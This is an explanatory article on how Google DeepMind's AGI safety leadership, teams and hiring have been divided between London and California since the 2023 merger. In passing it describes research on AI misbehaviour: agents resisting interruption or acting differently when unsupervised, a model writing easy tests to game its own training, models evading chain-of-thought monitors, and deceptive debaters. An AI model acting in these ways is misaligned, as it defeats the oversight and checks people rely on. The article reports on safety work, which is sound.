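# Google DeepMind's safety leadership between London and California since 2023

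## DeepMind, Google Brain and the 2023 merger

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and makes Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose AI models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, an in-house research team in Mountain View, California. The laboratory kept its headquarters in London and employed about 6,000 people by 2025. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, led the laboratory as chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

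A small part of the staff works on AGI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, and AGI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from such systems, including those that act against their makers' wishes. DeepMind's researchers led this work from London for years before the merger. Since then, the laboratory has gained safety leaders and researchers in California, and people elsewhere in Google have gained a say. Whether London is still the centre depends on which decisions one counts and how much was decided there before the merger.

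### The two laboratories

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI and then use it to work on humanity's other problems. Legg, who did much to popularise the term, told Patel in an October 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do, and possibly more. He said he would accept that one had arrived when it reached human level on a broad range of tests and people deliberately looking for gaps in its abilities could no longer find any. The laboratory's official wording is similar. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

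DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither was a Google product. Alba and Love (2023) wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, a Bloomberg report on the merger, that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also reported DeepMind separately from Google, under "Other Bets", a category for ventures with less immediate impact. It announced only in February 2023 that it would move DeepMind into its corporate costs.

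Google Brain was much more closely tied to the rest of the company. It began in 2011 at Google X, Google's division for experimental projects, and later became part of Google Research, the general research division. Its engineers built TensorFlow, software that outside developers could use to train their own neural networks. Google Research also produced the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals are based on.

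The same safety terms covered different jobs. In DeepMind's usage, alignment was one part of AGI safety. Shah and Irving (2022), in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, described the failure they wanted to avoid as an AI system knowingly acting against the wishes of its designers. This differs from a system failing because it is broken or incompetent.

"Responsible AI" was the name of a research area in Google Research, and the phrase usually covers harm from systems already in use, such as unfair treatment of some groups, leaks of private data or false information. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Rohin Shah, who led one of DeepMind's alignment teams, similarly mentioned colleagues working on ethics, fairness, bias, privacy and disinformation separately from those working on alignment. The division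 was not strict in practice, since Geoffrey Irving's team at DeepMind covered both broad AGI safety and the safety of large language models, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from LawZero, an AI safety organisation.

### Safety research in London before the merger

Legg was interested in the dangers of AGI before DeepMind was founded. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He took the estimate seriously enough to return to university, and wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Hassabis at University College London in 2009. In job interviews at DeepMind, he brought up how soon AGI might come and what it might do, partly to see how applicants reacted. He said many of them found the subject "completely bonkers".

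It is less certain when this interest became a team. TIME credits Legg with leading DeepMind's AGI technical safety team since the company's founding. The team became publicly known only in late 2016, when Business Insider reported that the London laboratory had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an "AI safety group". Business Insider added that it was unclear when the group had formed, so the team may predate 2016. The recruits were already interested in the problem or in the mathematics around it. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation focused on threats to humanity's survival, and Leike was also an associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ortega had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning.

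Their early work addressed a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. The designer has to define success, and a capable system may satisfy the letter of that definition while missing its purpose. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind in London, described an approach to this problem that he and Legg had worked on with researchers at OpenAI. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one, or calls a tie. A neural network called a reward predictor learns from these choices to score behaviour as the person would. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system to earn high scores.

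The researchers used this method to teach a small simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define in a formula. They also found that the method could fail if people stopped giving feedback during training. The robot drifted into movements the reward predictor had never seen, the predictor kept scoring them with no sign of uncertainty, and the robot learned strange behaviour that earned high scores. Training from human preferences later became a standard step in making chatbots, so at least one line of the London team's research reached products, including its own company's.

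Later in 2017 the group published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ortega, Everitt and colleagues, 2017), a set of small artificial environments, each testing for a problem such as an agent resisting interruption, causing needless side effects, or behaving differently when its supervisor is absent. The agent sees a reward, while the researchers also keep a hidden performance score that measures what they really want. If the reward and the hidden score differ, the designer has specified the wrong goal. If they agree but the agent still does badly, for example because its surroundings have changed since training, the agent lacks robustness. Two leading learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, did not solve the environments satisfactorily.

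In September 2018 the team opened a research blog. Krakovna, who posts as Vika on the forum LessWrong, announced it there in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). The blog's first post, by Ortega and his colleague Vishal Maini, kept specification and robustness and added assurance, the means to monitor and control a system while it runs.

By 2022 DeepMind's Technical AGI Safety unit had at least two teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and both were hiring. Shah and Irving wrote the job advertisement together in May of that year. They described a rough division of labour in which Alignment would generate approaches and Scalable Alignment would make approaches work on the largest models.

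Shah's Alignment team ran many small projects at once. Some were conceptual, such as examining arguments about how hard alignment is. Others were experiments, such as building demonstrations of systems that learn a goal nobody intended, or studying "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Members had a lot of freedom and often disagreed about the alignment problem, but every new project needed a written account of how it would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

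Irving's Scalable Alignment team had fewer and larger projects, mostly on language models. It started from the observation that people are unreliable judges of an AI system's work because they miss subtle errors or lack the time and context to check a long answer. Irving and his colleagues wanted AI systems to help with the checking. In a scheme called debate, two systems argue against each other before a human judge, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The team also wanted a model's explanations to match the reasoning it actually uses, since a fluent explanation invented afterwards would mislead the judge. And it planned red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to expose failures that ordinary use would not show. Irving confirms in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the team before he joined the UK government's AI institute.

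All these jobs were in London. Shah and Irving welcomed applicants from abroad who were willing to move there, and DeepMind's general policy ruled out remote work. This is the firmest evidence of where AGI safety research happened before the merger, though a job advertisement doesn't show where every existing member worked. The work also involved people outside the two teams. More than 100 people at DeepMind attended a two-hour workshop on alignment, and the Scalable Alignment team worked closely with the people who trained large language models.

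### The attempts at independence

DeepMind's managers led its research but did not control the company, which Google had owned since 2014. The sale came with an AI ethics board, whose members DeepMind declined to name. For years afterwards, the London executives sought a structure that would limit Google's power to direct the company.

Alphabet called off talks about DeepMind's legal structure in April 2021, according to Singh (2021), who summarised a Wall Street Journal report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company with Alphabet as one owner, and a legal form that non-profit groups use. DeepMind got neither, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review its work.

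The decision was Alphabet's, though one can read the episode as proof of London's standing, since few subsidiaries could get a parent company to discuss such a request at all. Two years before the merger, DeepMind's managers had wide freedom over what their researchers studied but no power to guarantee that freedom. Google already had a majority on the body that reviewed their work on ethical grounds, whichever city its members worked in. London therefore lacked full authority over safety even before 2023.

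### The announcements of April 2023

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg had reported the day before that some Google employees thought the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms in its hurry to catch up.

Pichai and Hassabis described the new structure to employees and the public in *Google DeepMind*. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, made Hassabis chief executive of the new unit, responsible for developing Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist. He would report to Pichai, serve both Google Research and Google DeepMind, and lead the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of powerful models able to handle more than text. Although this was nominally a promotion, two people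 familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Of the two men, that left only Hassabis running a large organisation.

Hassabis named the next level of leadership in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Eli Collins would join his leadership group as vice-president of product, and Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership, reporting to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board, drawn from across the merged groups, to oversee the progress and direction of research. Hassabis, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Legg were to choose its members over the following days.

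Pichai and Hassabis both mentioned safety in their messages, but the structure they described hardly included it. Pichai wrote of building more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", and Hassabis used nearly the same words. Neither mentioned the Alignment team, the Scalable Alignment team or anyone responsible for safety. Legg appeared only as one of the five people choosing the board. His new title, chief AGI scientist, is in TIME's profile from later that year. Hassabis wrote that the unit had "to simplify the way we make decisions", but he didn't explain which decisions he meant or who would make them.

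Pichai said that responsible AI research would stay outside Google DeepMind, in Google Research. That division would now report to James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society. Google DeepMind therefore started with the company's AGI safety researchers, while a separate division kept a research programme on responsible AI.

Neither message named a city; Alba and Love placed DeepMind in London and Google in Mountain View. The announcements are therefore not evidence that safety work moved in April 2023, nor did they include a promise that it would stay where it was. The research seems to have continued. In an interview published that June, Shah told Wiblin and Harris that he was still "building and leading" the Alignment team, one of two safety-focused teams, and described work on better human feedback, on understanding the internal workings of models and on tests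 for dangerous abilities. A larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation followed only in 2024.

### The decisions behind "safety leadership"

Reports of a new head of safety, or of a team's move, tend to treat safety leadership as one job. At a laboratory that both studies future AI and sells present AI, it covers at least six kinds of decision:

- Research direction: which dangers the safety researchers study, and which lines of work they drop.
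- Hiring: whom the laboratory takes on for this work, and in which office. A team that recruits in one city for several years will end up there, whatever its leader's address.
- Model training: which examples, instructions and rewards shape the behaviour of the Gemini models that people use.
- Approval of models: whether a finished model is safe enough to release, and with what safeguards.
- Testing for harm: what testers look for, from help with weapons to bias against some users, and how hard they look.
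- Executive control: who sets budgets, appoints the people who make all these choices, and can overrule them.

Different people can make these decisions, and they need not work in the same office. In the same interview, Shah described the gap between research and training. He thought it plausible that a laboratory would build a very powerful system with a poor alignment technique even though its own experts could have named a cheaper and better one if asked. He therefore expected to do the most good by advising an AGI laboratory, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. Such an adviser may direct research in London while an engineer in Mountain View decides whether to use the results. An approval committee may have members in both places and meet by video. The laboratory's chief executive may work in London and still answer to Pichai, as DeepMind's managers found in 2021 when Alphabet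 ended their talks. A safety lead who moves to California keeps the authority of the post, which may not include the power to hold back a model.

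## Who leads AGI safety research

In 2022 Shah and Irving each ran an AGI safety team in London. By 2025 a single team led by Shah had replaced both. Shah reported to Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Google DeepMind had hired to run a new safety organisation.

### The organisation announced in February 2024

Google DeepMind announced a new organisation called AI Safety and Alignment on 21 February 2024. It combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers who specialised in generative AI, according to TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024). At the time, Gemini would write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election and invent a play-by-play of a future Super Bowl when prompted the right way.

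Most of the organisation's teams were to build safeguards into Gemini models, both current and in development. Their first concerns were bad medical advice, child safety and the amplification of bias. A new team would work on AGI safety, and the organisation also planned to study longer-term dangers such as AI that helps terrorists or destabilises society. Dragan thus led some of both kinds of work, which the 2023 merger had left separate.

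The new AGI safety team was in the United States and would work alongside Scalable Alignment, the London team that Irving had led, on much the same problem. Google didn't explain why it wanted two groups. TechCrunch suggested, in what it called speculation, that a team near Google's headquarters would be useful while the company was racing its rivals and trying to look responsible. Google also declined to say how many people it would hire.

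Dragan had written her doctorate on robots that infer what people want, and had been a staff research scientist at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. At Berkeley she ran a laboratory on how people interact with AI systems and robots. She kept that post and split her time between Berkeley and DeepMind, so TechCrunch asked whether a problem this serious needed a full-time director. She replied that the two sets of research complemented each other.

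Dragan told TechCrunch that Hassabis and Legg had been excited to bring her in, partly for her research experience and partly for her view of an old dispute in the field. Some researchers treat present-day harms and future catastrophes as rival priorities, but Dragan thought the technical remedies often overlap, so that work on one helps with the other. If her account is right, two of DeepMind's founders wanted an American academic to lead the safety teams, which doesn't support the idea that managers in Mountain View imposed her on London.

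### From two London teams to ASAT

Irving, one of the two team leaders in London's AGI safety work, left at about the same time to join the British government's AI Safety Institute. The institute announced his appointment in February 2024, as the technology news site UKTN (2024) reported.

The two London teams became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), Google DeepMind's main technical team on catastrophic and existential risk. The date of the change isn't public, but two accounts narrow it down. TechCrunch still described Scalable Alignment as a separate team in February 2024. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and his teammate Seb Farquhar recalled that ASAT was already doing much of the company's work on dangerous capabilities at the time of their previous summary, in August 2024.

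What happened to the new American team is less clear. Its remit was so similar to ASAT's that ASAT probably absorbed it, but Shah has traced ASAT's origins only to the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams.

By February 2025 ASAT had two themes, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment included mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal calculations to work out how it reaches its answers, and amplified oversight, which helps a weak supervisor give good feedback to a stronger AI system. Frontier Safety covered the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities.

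The research direction Irving had led in London continued under other people for more than two years after he left the company. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that most of the effort in amplified oversight still went into forms of debate, the scheme his team had pursued. One of the team's theoretical results addresses a weakness in the original idea. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest opponent then can't tell which of them contains the mistake. In the team's revised scheme, prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake and instead gives a probability for each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which of these probabilities is unreasonable, but can't, because the confusion that keeps the opponent from finding the mistake also keeps the debater from identifying an unreasonable probability.

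### The leaders in 2025 and their later posts

While recruiting for ASAT in February 2025, Shah listed its leadership as Dragan, himself, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Legg as executive sponsor. Dafoe also had a separate AI governance team. Shah didn't define "executive sponsor", but in large companies it usually means a senior person who supports a team among other executives without running it day to day. TIME had called Legg the AGI safety team's leader in 2023, so he may have stepped back, or the new title may just describe his existing role more exactly.

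The first public sign that Dragan's job had changed came later that year. In the abstract of her July 2025 talk, *What to optimize for*, she said she was working on the Gemini model but gave no job title. Shah told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Dragan had begun as head of safety and was now his manager and co-lead of Gemini post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves with users. The interview came out in June 2026, but he and the interviewer spoke of Gemini 3 Pro as a recent release and of 2026 as still to come, which suggests that they recorded it near the end of 2025.

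The move gave Dragan direct influence over Google's main product, and at that point she still oversaw ASAT. The title "head of safety" is hard to use after her move, because Shah was by then leading the AGI safety research and his manager had another job.

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* described ASAT as led by Shah (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). Neither that post nor Farquhar and Shah's summary of the team's research that month mentioned Dragan. Both posts also omitted Legg, Dafoe and Orr, so her absence from them doesn't show that she had left.

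Two months later, Dragan and Shah were still publishing together. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays about a world with AGI, launched on 16 September. Shah and Dragan wrote one of the first essays. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, they argued that developers should keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people, and criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in readability. The summary describes both as DeepMind researchers and Legg as chief AGI scientist. Legg heads the institute with Hassabis and Manyika.

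Dragan's exact title in late 2026 is less certain. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI still lists her as Director of AI Safety and Alignment in an undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, which probably predates her move. The best evidence for her current role is Shah's description of her as co-lead of Gemini post-training. After that description, in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind and Gemini, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. No public source shows whether Dragan's post changed in that reorganisation, or whether anyone succeeded her as head of AI Safety and Alignment.

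| Person | Role in AGI safety research | Place of work | Dated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Executive sponsor of ASAT in February 2025; still chief AGI scientist in September 2026 | Not established | ASAT's recruitment notice, February 2025; 凤凰网, September 2026 |
| Anca Dragan | Head of AI Safety and Alignment from February 2024; later co-lead of Gemini post-training and Shah's manager | UC Berkeley for her university post; her Google DeepMind office is not established | TechCrunch, February 2024; 80,000 Hours, June 2026 |
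| Rohin Shah | Leader of ASAT | Not established | Farquhar and Shah, July 2026 |
| Allan Dafoe | Member of ASAT's leadership in February 2025 | Not established | ASAT's recruitment notice, February 2025 |
| Dave Orr | Member of ASAT's leadership in February 2025 | Not established | ASAT's recruitment notice, February 2025 |

There is little evidence of where Google DeepMind's safety leaders work, so any account of how they are split between London and California is uncertain. Shah most likely works in London, because his Alignment team recruited only there in 2022. But those vacancies were four years ago, and he may have changed offices since. There is even less evidence of where Dafoe and Orr work.

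### How ASAT chooses its projects

In February 2025, Shah explained the procedure for deciding what the researchers study. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that the team's thinking about research had mostly stayed the same.

Projects start with researchers, since managers don't generally assign topics. A researcher with an idea has to persuade Shah that it has a decent theory of change, meaning a believable account of how the results would reduce the danger, and then find enough colleagues to join for the project to advance at a reasonable speed. Frontier Safety was a partial exception, because managers there assigned people to tasks somewhat more often.

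Shah has said that he tends to prefer "roofshots", simple and fairly obvious projects that someone has to foresee and carry out well, to "moonshots" that depend on a breakthrough. He expects a steady series of roofshots to make more progress in less time. He also considers whether a project suits a team inside Google. It should either produce something that Google DeepMind will eventually want to use, or require resources that outsiders lack, such as huge computing power or access to the best models' internals. He used to think that the team should work on whatever mattered most, but changed his mind after concluding that plenty of important work met one of these conditions and that the rest wasn't much more important.

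One of Shah's examples of a roofshot is a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Suppose an AI system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to write easy tests, because they make the later program look successful. Under MONA, trainers reward the first step only for how good the tests seem to an overseer who considers what they will lead to. The system then gains nothing by preparing the cheat, even if the overseer would never have noticed it. The drawback is that a brilliant step the overseer can't understand also goes unrewarded. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the underlying idea was very old and that the team's main contribution was to show it working with existing language models, which is how he thinks most progress gets made.

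Shah tends to steer ideas that fail his test towards outside collaborators or MATS, a programme in which established researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety. By early 2025 about ten ASAT members were doing a substantial amount of this mentoring, and in a year they had supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

Shah guessed that his own views drove roughly half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. He was counting his formal authority, the colleagues he persuades, and the colleagues who simply defer to him. The figure is imprecise, but he is the person best placed to estimate it. By that estimate, about half of the direction of ASAT's research is set wherever Shah works and would move with him even if the organisation chart stayed the same, while his colleagues set the rest from wherever they are. ASAT's recruits bring their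 own ideas and choose among projects, so each new office gains a share in the agenda, which it would not if one office handed out all the tasks.

The team's changes of direction fit this picture of shared control. Its interpretability group, led by Neel Nanda, used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. The group tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues presented the change as their group's own decision. They had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and now chose problems where interpretability specialists had an advantage and measured progress by experiment. Their reasoning is close to Shah's, but an outsider can't tell whether they took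 it from him or he took it from them.

An argument that Shah makes himself has influenced research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Shah and Farquhar recall disagreeing, around 2024, with the many researchers who dismissed this text as an unreliable guide to what a model was doing. They thought that the unreliable cases were mostly easy tasks, which a model could do without writing out its reasoning. In a transformer, information can flow from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text that the model writes, so on a hard task the model has to use the text as working memory. The team tested this and found that models struggled to evade monitors when they needed the written reasoning to do the task. It then defined opaque serial depth, a measure of how many steps in a row a given model design can compute without writing anything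 readable. Shah and Dragan raised the same concern publicly in an essay they published in September 2026.

ASAT's record since 2025 also suggests that Dragan's change of job had little effect on its agenda. In February 2025, Shah listed six things he hoped the team would do by the end of the year and guessed that it would manage four or five. The July 2026 summary includes several of them: a published plan for AGI safety, tests of whether models can act stealthily, the research on written reasoning, and classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for misuse. The hoped-for demonstration that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task had not appeared, though work on it continued.

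However, Shah and his researchers don't decide alone what to work on. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now has a research area, Deep Alignment, whose projects need the cooperation of Gemini's teams. The people who train Gemini have a say in which of these projects are worth trying, since research they won't adopt fails at its purpose.

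### Whether leadership moved or grew

AGI safety leadership does not appear to have moved from London to California. Irving is the London leader most likely to have been displaced, but he left for the British government, and no source suggests that Dragan took over his team. Its work went into ASAT under Shah, who had led the other London team and now had more people and a wider remit. Legg also stayed, as did some of the early researchers. Krakovna and Tom Everitt, a co-author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, were both core contributors to the laboratory's 2025 plan for AGI safety.

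Only Dragan's post was clearly new, since nobody is on record as having run a combined organisation for AGI safety and Gemini safety before February 2024. Dafoe and Orr were also additions to the published leadership, because the 2022 advertisement had come from Shah and Irving alone. Without evidence of where Dafoe and Orr work, they can't be counted for either city.

So "added to" describes the appointments better than "moved", though an addition can still shift power. Shah told 80,000 Hours that ASAT's role in decisions about models is advisory and that he takes a serious concern to Dragan, who passes it higher if she agrees. London's leading AGI safety researcher therefore depends on a manager with strong California ties to pass on his objections. Her influence over Gemini may well make her a better advocate than a head of safety with no product to run, but it also gives her a product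 to deliver.

"Moved" is a fair description of one part of the research, Frontier Safety. In 2024 ASAT did much of this work itself. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the work was spread across a huge number of teams throughout Google. ASAT still contributes but can no longer direct all of it, and no other single research team can either. Shah and Farquhar present this as growth, and they are surely right that more people now work on the problem, but the London team also lost control over something it had started.

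Shah's interview is the most direct evidence of where the remaining research is based. He said that the laboratory as a whole was by then split fairly evenly between London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but that for safety "the locus of attention is in London". He was explaining why other researchers overlooked his team's papers, which he attributed to the team being less connected to the word of mouth through which ideas spread. His remark is easier to trust because he was admitting a disadvantage. But the interview dates from around the end of 2025, and he added that the team was already expanding into the Bay Area.

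## Where the safety researchers are hired

In May 2022, anyone joining DeepMind's AGI safety teams had to work in London. By February 2024, applicants could choose California instead.

### The cities in the adverts

One reader of Shah and Irving's 2022 advertisement guessed that 90% of interested people living outside London wouldn't move there for the job, even with a free visa. Someone replying for DeepMind agreed that the London rule was losing the teams a lot of potential talent, but thought they also gained from working together in person, and didn't feel strongly enough to ask for an exception to the company's ban on remote work.

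Hiring in a second region solves much of this problem without remote work. In a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shah (2024) advertised for research scientists and research engineers in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, with three days a week in the office. He said applications would stay open for at least two more weeks, until 1 March, so he must have written in mid-February, a few days before Google DeepMind announced its AI Safety and Alignment organisation and the new American team. The previous known call, from 2022, was for London, so Google DeepMind could have added California at any point in the 21 months between the two calls, before or after the merger.

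Shah's February 2025 call for ASAT applicants offered the same three cities and perhaps New York. Google DeepMind's formal advert, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment* (2025), covered both ASAT and the Gemini Safety teams. It also listed Zurich, but only for Gemini Safety. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah were flexible about location, but expected most people to be "most productive in either San Francisco or London". They provided separate application forms for the United States and Britain.

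Google DeepMind advertised the engineering job separately in Britain and the United States. It posted *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) for London on 23 July. On 14 August it posted an American advert with the same title (2026), which let applicants choose between San Francisco, Mountain View and New York.

| Date | Team or post | Cities offered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
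| May 2022 | Alignment and Scalable Alignment | London | Shah and Irving |
| February 2024 | AI Safety and Alignment | San Francisco, Mountain View, London | Shah |
| February 2025 | ASAT | San Francisco, Mountain View, London, perhaps New York | ASAT's recruitment notice |
| July 2026 | ASAT | Flexible, but San Francisco or London for most people | Farquhar and Shah |
| 23 July 2026 | ASAT research engineer | London | Google DeepMind |
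| 14 August 2026 | ASAT research engineer | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York | Google DeepMind |

London remained an option in every general call, so managers added California without giving up their original base. Farquhar and Shah chose San Francisco, although Google has its headquarters in Mountain View. Because people tend to be most productive near their colleagues, this choice may mean that ASAT's Californian researchers are mostly in San Francisco, at some distance from Google's senior management.

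The jobs board on the website of the Effective Altruism philanthropic movement already listed an American version of the engineering advert in July, so the three weeks between the two adverts don't show that London had priority.

The adverts describe nearly the same work, including research on interpretability, debate and the control of AI agents that might act against the company. Google DeepMind wrote in the London advert, but not the American one, that the team advises executive leadership on safety through the Frontier Safety Framework. Recruits in London may therefore work more closely with the people who brief executives, but the evidence is thin. The American advert also lacks London's list of priority areas for hiring, so someone may simply have shortened the text.

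Other vacancies also make a strict division between the cities unlikely. A 2026 Google DeepMind advert for work on catastrophic risks, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, listed London, New York and San Francisco as locations. Effective Altruism listed two adverts that year for a research engineer in "Safety Oversight", one in London and one in Mountain View.

### What an advert can show

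An advert is evidence of where managers are willing to hire, but not of where people accept jobs. Everyone who joined through the 2025 call could have picked the same city, and researchers can transfer between offices without an advert. Pay may also influence the choice. The American advert offers $174,000 to $253,000 a year, plus a bonus and shares, but the London one doesn't list a salary.

Job boards can also make a post look more local than it is. Built In, an American recruitment site, headed the joint advert from 2025 "London", although the text offered five cities. It used the same heading for Google DeepMind's 2024 vacancy for an *AGI Safety Manager*. The heading alone is weak evidence that the laboratory wanted its safety managers in London.

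A job advert is even weaker evidence of where people make decisions. A recruit in San Francisco may join a project led from London, or lead one whose other members are in London. In its advert for a *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, Google DeepMind described a "virtual team" spread over Mountain View, New York, London and Zurich. Recruits gain some influence over ASAT's research, but that doesn't give them a say in whether Google releases a model.

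### The size of the team

In August 2024 the researchers reported that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. A reader who asked for the team's size was told that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. The range excluded people working on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate attack.

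The team nearly doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). Dividing 30 and 50 by 1.90 gives roughly 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, and so a net gain of roughly 14 to 24. These numbers are approximate because the researchers calculated growth using one particular boundary for the team, though they expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

This does not show which city the growth happened in. The 39% rise came before the earliest known offer of a job in California, so much of it was probably in London. But the merger may also have brought in researchers who already worked for Google in Mountain View.

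The growth rates put a rough limit on how far the balance could have shifted by August 2024. If the whole team worked in London at the end of 2022, as that year's advertisement suggests, and nobody left, London would still have had about 53% of the team (1 ÷ 1.90) even if every later recruit had worked in California. Some people did leave, including Irving, and managers could have replaced them in California. A Californian majority was therefore possible, but only if London had lost people and nearly all the hiring had happened in California. That seems unlikely, given that Shah still placed the centre of the laboratory's safety work in London more than a year later.

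No newer headcount is public, nor is any count by office. The team wanted to grow, and in February 2025 Shah called people its biggest shortage by far. He estimated that increasing staff by less than 25% would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. He set that limit because when a team grows too fast, another recruit can do more harm than good. He also thought that Anthropic, a rival AI company, probably had a substantially larger safety team, and he didn't expect to hold another public hiring round that year.

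When Wiblin interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours on 4 December 2025, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Shah said ASAT had plenty of ideas but found it harder to put them into practice, because a change that makes Gemini safer can unexpectedly damage something else, such as its speed or its command of a language. He increasingly wanted people who would put obvious improvements into use, which meant more software engineering and less machine learning research than two years earlier.

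This could affect where the team grows next. An engineer who has to get a change into Gemini works with the people who build it, so managers have a reason to hire near those people. The 2026 adverts fit Shah's description, since the duties in both countries include building control systems into production and working with product teams. But it is hard to tell which office will get which kind of work because, according to Farquhar and Shah, successful applicants meet possible teams in the last round, after a screening interview and about four remote interviews.

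### Staff numbers for the whole laboratory

Figures for all of Google DeepMind are easier to find but reveal little about where ASAT is based. A team of 50 would be less than 1% of the laboratory's roughly 6,000 employees and could move to another country without noticeably changing those figures.

DeepMind still exists in law as DeepMind Technologies Limited, a London company that sells research and development to the rest of Alphabet. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 contains no headcount, because other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. The directors also stated that the 2023 merger had no effect on the company's operations.

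The company's accounts show that staff and related costs rose about 22%, from £826.2 million in 2023 to £1,011.9 million in 2024. The rise could reflect higher pay as easily as more staff. Total administrative expenses fell from £1,391 million to £1,114 million over the same period, but the directors attributed this to lower charges from other Alphabet companies, so the fall isn't evidence that researchers left London.

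City AM, a London business newspaper, reported in October 2025 that Google's UK division had cut its headcount from 7,422 to 7,029 during 2024. The newspaper gave no separate figure for Google DeepMind.

A union application gives a partial count of Google DeepMind's British workforce. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarised a WIRED report that two unions had asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which resolves disputes between British employers and unions, for a ballot on behalf of staff who object to military contracts. If the application succeeds, about 1,000 people in product-focused roles will qualify for membership. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out other kinds of jobs, and it isn't clear whether ASAT's researchers would count as product-focused.

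*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an August article in Fortune, includes an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki compiled the data in August, before that quarter had ended.

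Zeki estimated that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by 27% a year, slightly above the sector's average of 23% since 2022. OpenAI grew by about 97% a year and Anthropic by 152%, both from much smaller bases. ASAT's reported growth in 2023 and early 2024 was faster than Google DeepMind's average, although the two sources count different people over different periods.

Zeki's figures cover the whole laboratory and don't show whether safety researchers left at the same rate as their colleagues. The analysis follows 20,900 people at ten companies and may miss people whose jobs have little public information. It excludes managers and executives, so the departures of senior executives in 2026 don't explain the change in the ratio.

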